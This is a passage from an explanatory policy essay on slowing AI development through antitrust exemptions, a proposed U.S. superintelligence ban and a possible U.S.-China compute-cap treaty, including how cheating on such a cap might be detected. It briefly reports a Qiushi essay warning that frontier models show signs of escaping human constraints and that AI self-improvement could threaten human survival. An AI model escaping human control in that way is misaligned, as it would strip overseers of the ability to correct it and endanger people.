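The critics are right to resist a broad antitrust exemption, which could also protect ordinary collusion. But a company might sincerely, and without contradiction, want both a law that binds everyone and permission to slow down with its rivals until Congress passes one.

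An exemption may also be unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law already distinguishes genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Felstead wants at least clearer guidance from regulators, and a narrow mechanism with conditions that keep it from becoming a cover for a cartel. Sensible conditions might include a limit set by the government, outside inspectors, an end date and a ban on discussing prices.

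An exemption would make it less risky for developers to restrain themselves, but it would not punish those who cheat. The lower risk might be enough if developers face a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need an enforceable contract. An exemption would help with that too, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements.

### A legal ban

Congress could avoid the antitrust dispute by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

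If developers expected the government to enforce the ban, it would remove the largest prize in the race. A company has much less reason to hurry towards superintelligence if it is not allowed to build or sell it. The ban would reduce the incentive to hurry more than a fine or a waiting period would, and in Gan's model, competition for the prize accounted for much of the race's speed. Developers would still compete to make the best legal models, so they would have a reason to work as close to the legal limit as possible.

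A ban's effect depends on which systems it covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw systems that already exist. A narrower definition would spare those systems but might let a developer build a nearly as dangerous one that lacked one of the traits in the definition.

Other opponents reject any halt. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. Leicht thinks stopping and then resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. But he expects frightened politicians to adopt crude measures, such as shutting down one or two developers, if nobody has prepared better ones.

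In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to slow the same activity with a waiting period, so the two sides are closer on it than on superintelligence as a whole. Both policies would need inspectors who could tell whether an AI was doing the research or only helping.

### Agreement with China

American law can't stop a developer in China. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, the lead would last 12 to 24 months. It might last longer if Chinese companies rely on copying American advances, or if export controls keep them short of chips. The United States can therefore show some restraint without an agreement, but it can't slow down indefinitely if it wants to stay ahead.

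*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a possible deal in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of calculations in a training run. The coalition would track AI chips and check how they are used, because neither side would trust the other's word. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but current AI applications would remain available.

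The type of limit affects who would want to sign. Suppose American models score 100 on a capability scale and Chinese models score 90. A cap of 110 would eventually let both reach 110, erasing the American lead. A speed limit of 5 points a year would preserve the 10-point lead for as long as both sides kept to it. China therefore has more reason to accept the cap, while the United States has more reason to accept the speed limit. Either government might still accept the limit it liked less if it thought an unrestrained race was dangerous enough.

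China's government has recently shown more concern about that danger. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

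The essay and the domestic safety standards weaken the argument that China will race whatever the United States does, although the essay is not an offer to negotiate and the standards don't limit how capable China's models become. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the race between countries, holding back is the better choice if it makes the rival likely enough to hold back too.

The two governments would still have to detect cheating. The hotline they are planning for AI incidents could carry a warning about an accident, but it would not reveal a secret training run. Chip tracking might reveal a large one, but it would work less well as algorithms improved. If the computation needed to train a model with a given capability halved every year, the cap would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to block equally capable models, and inspectors would have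 to find much smaller groups of chips. *An International Agreement* judged its plan technically sufficient for the AI of 2025, but warned that further advances could undermine it.
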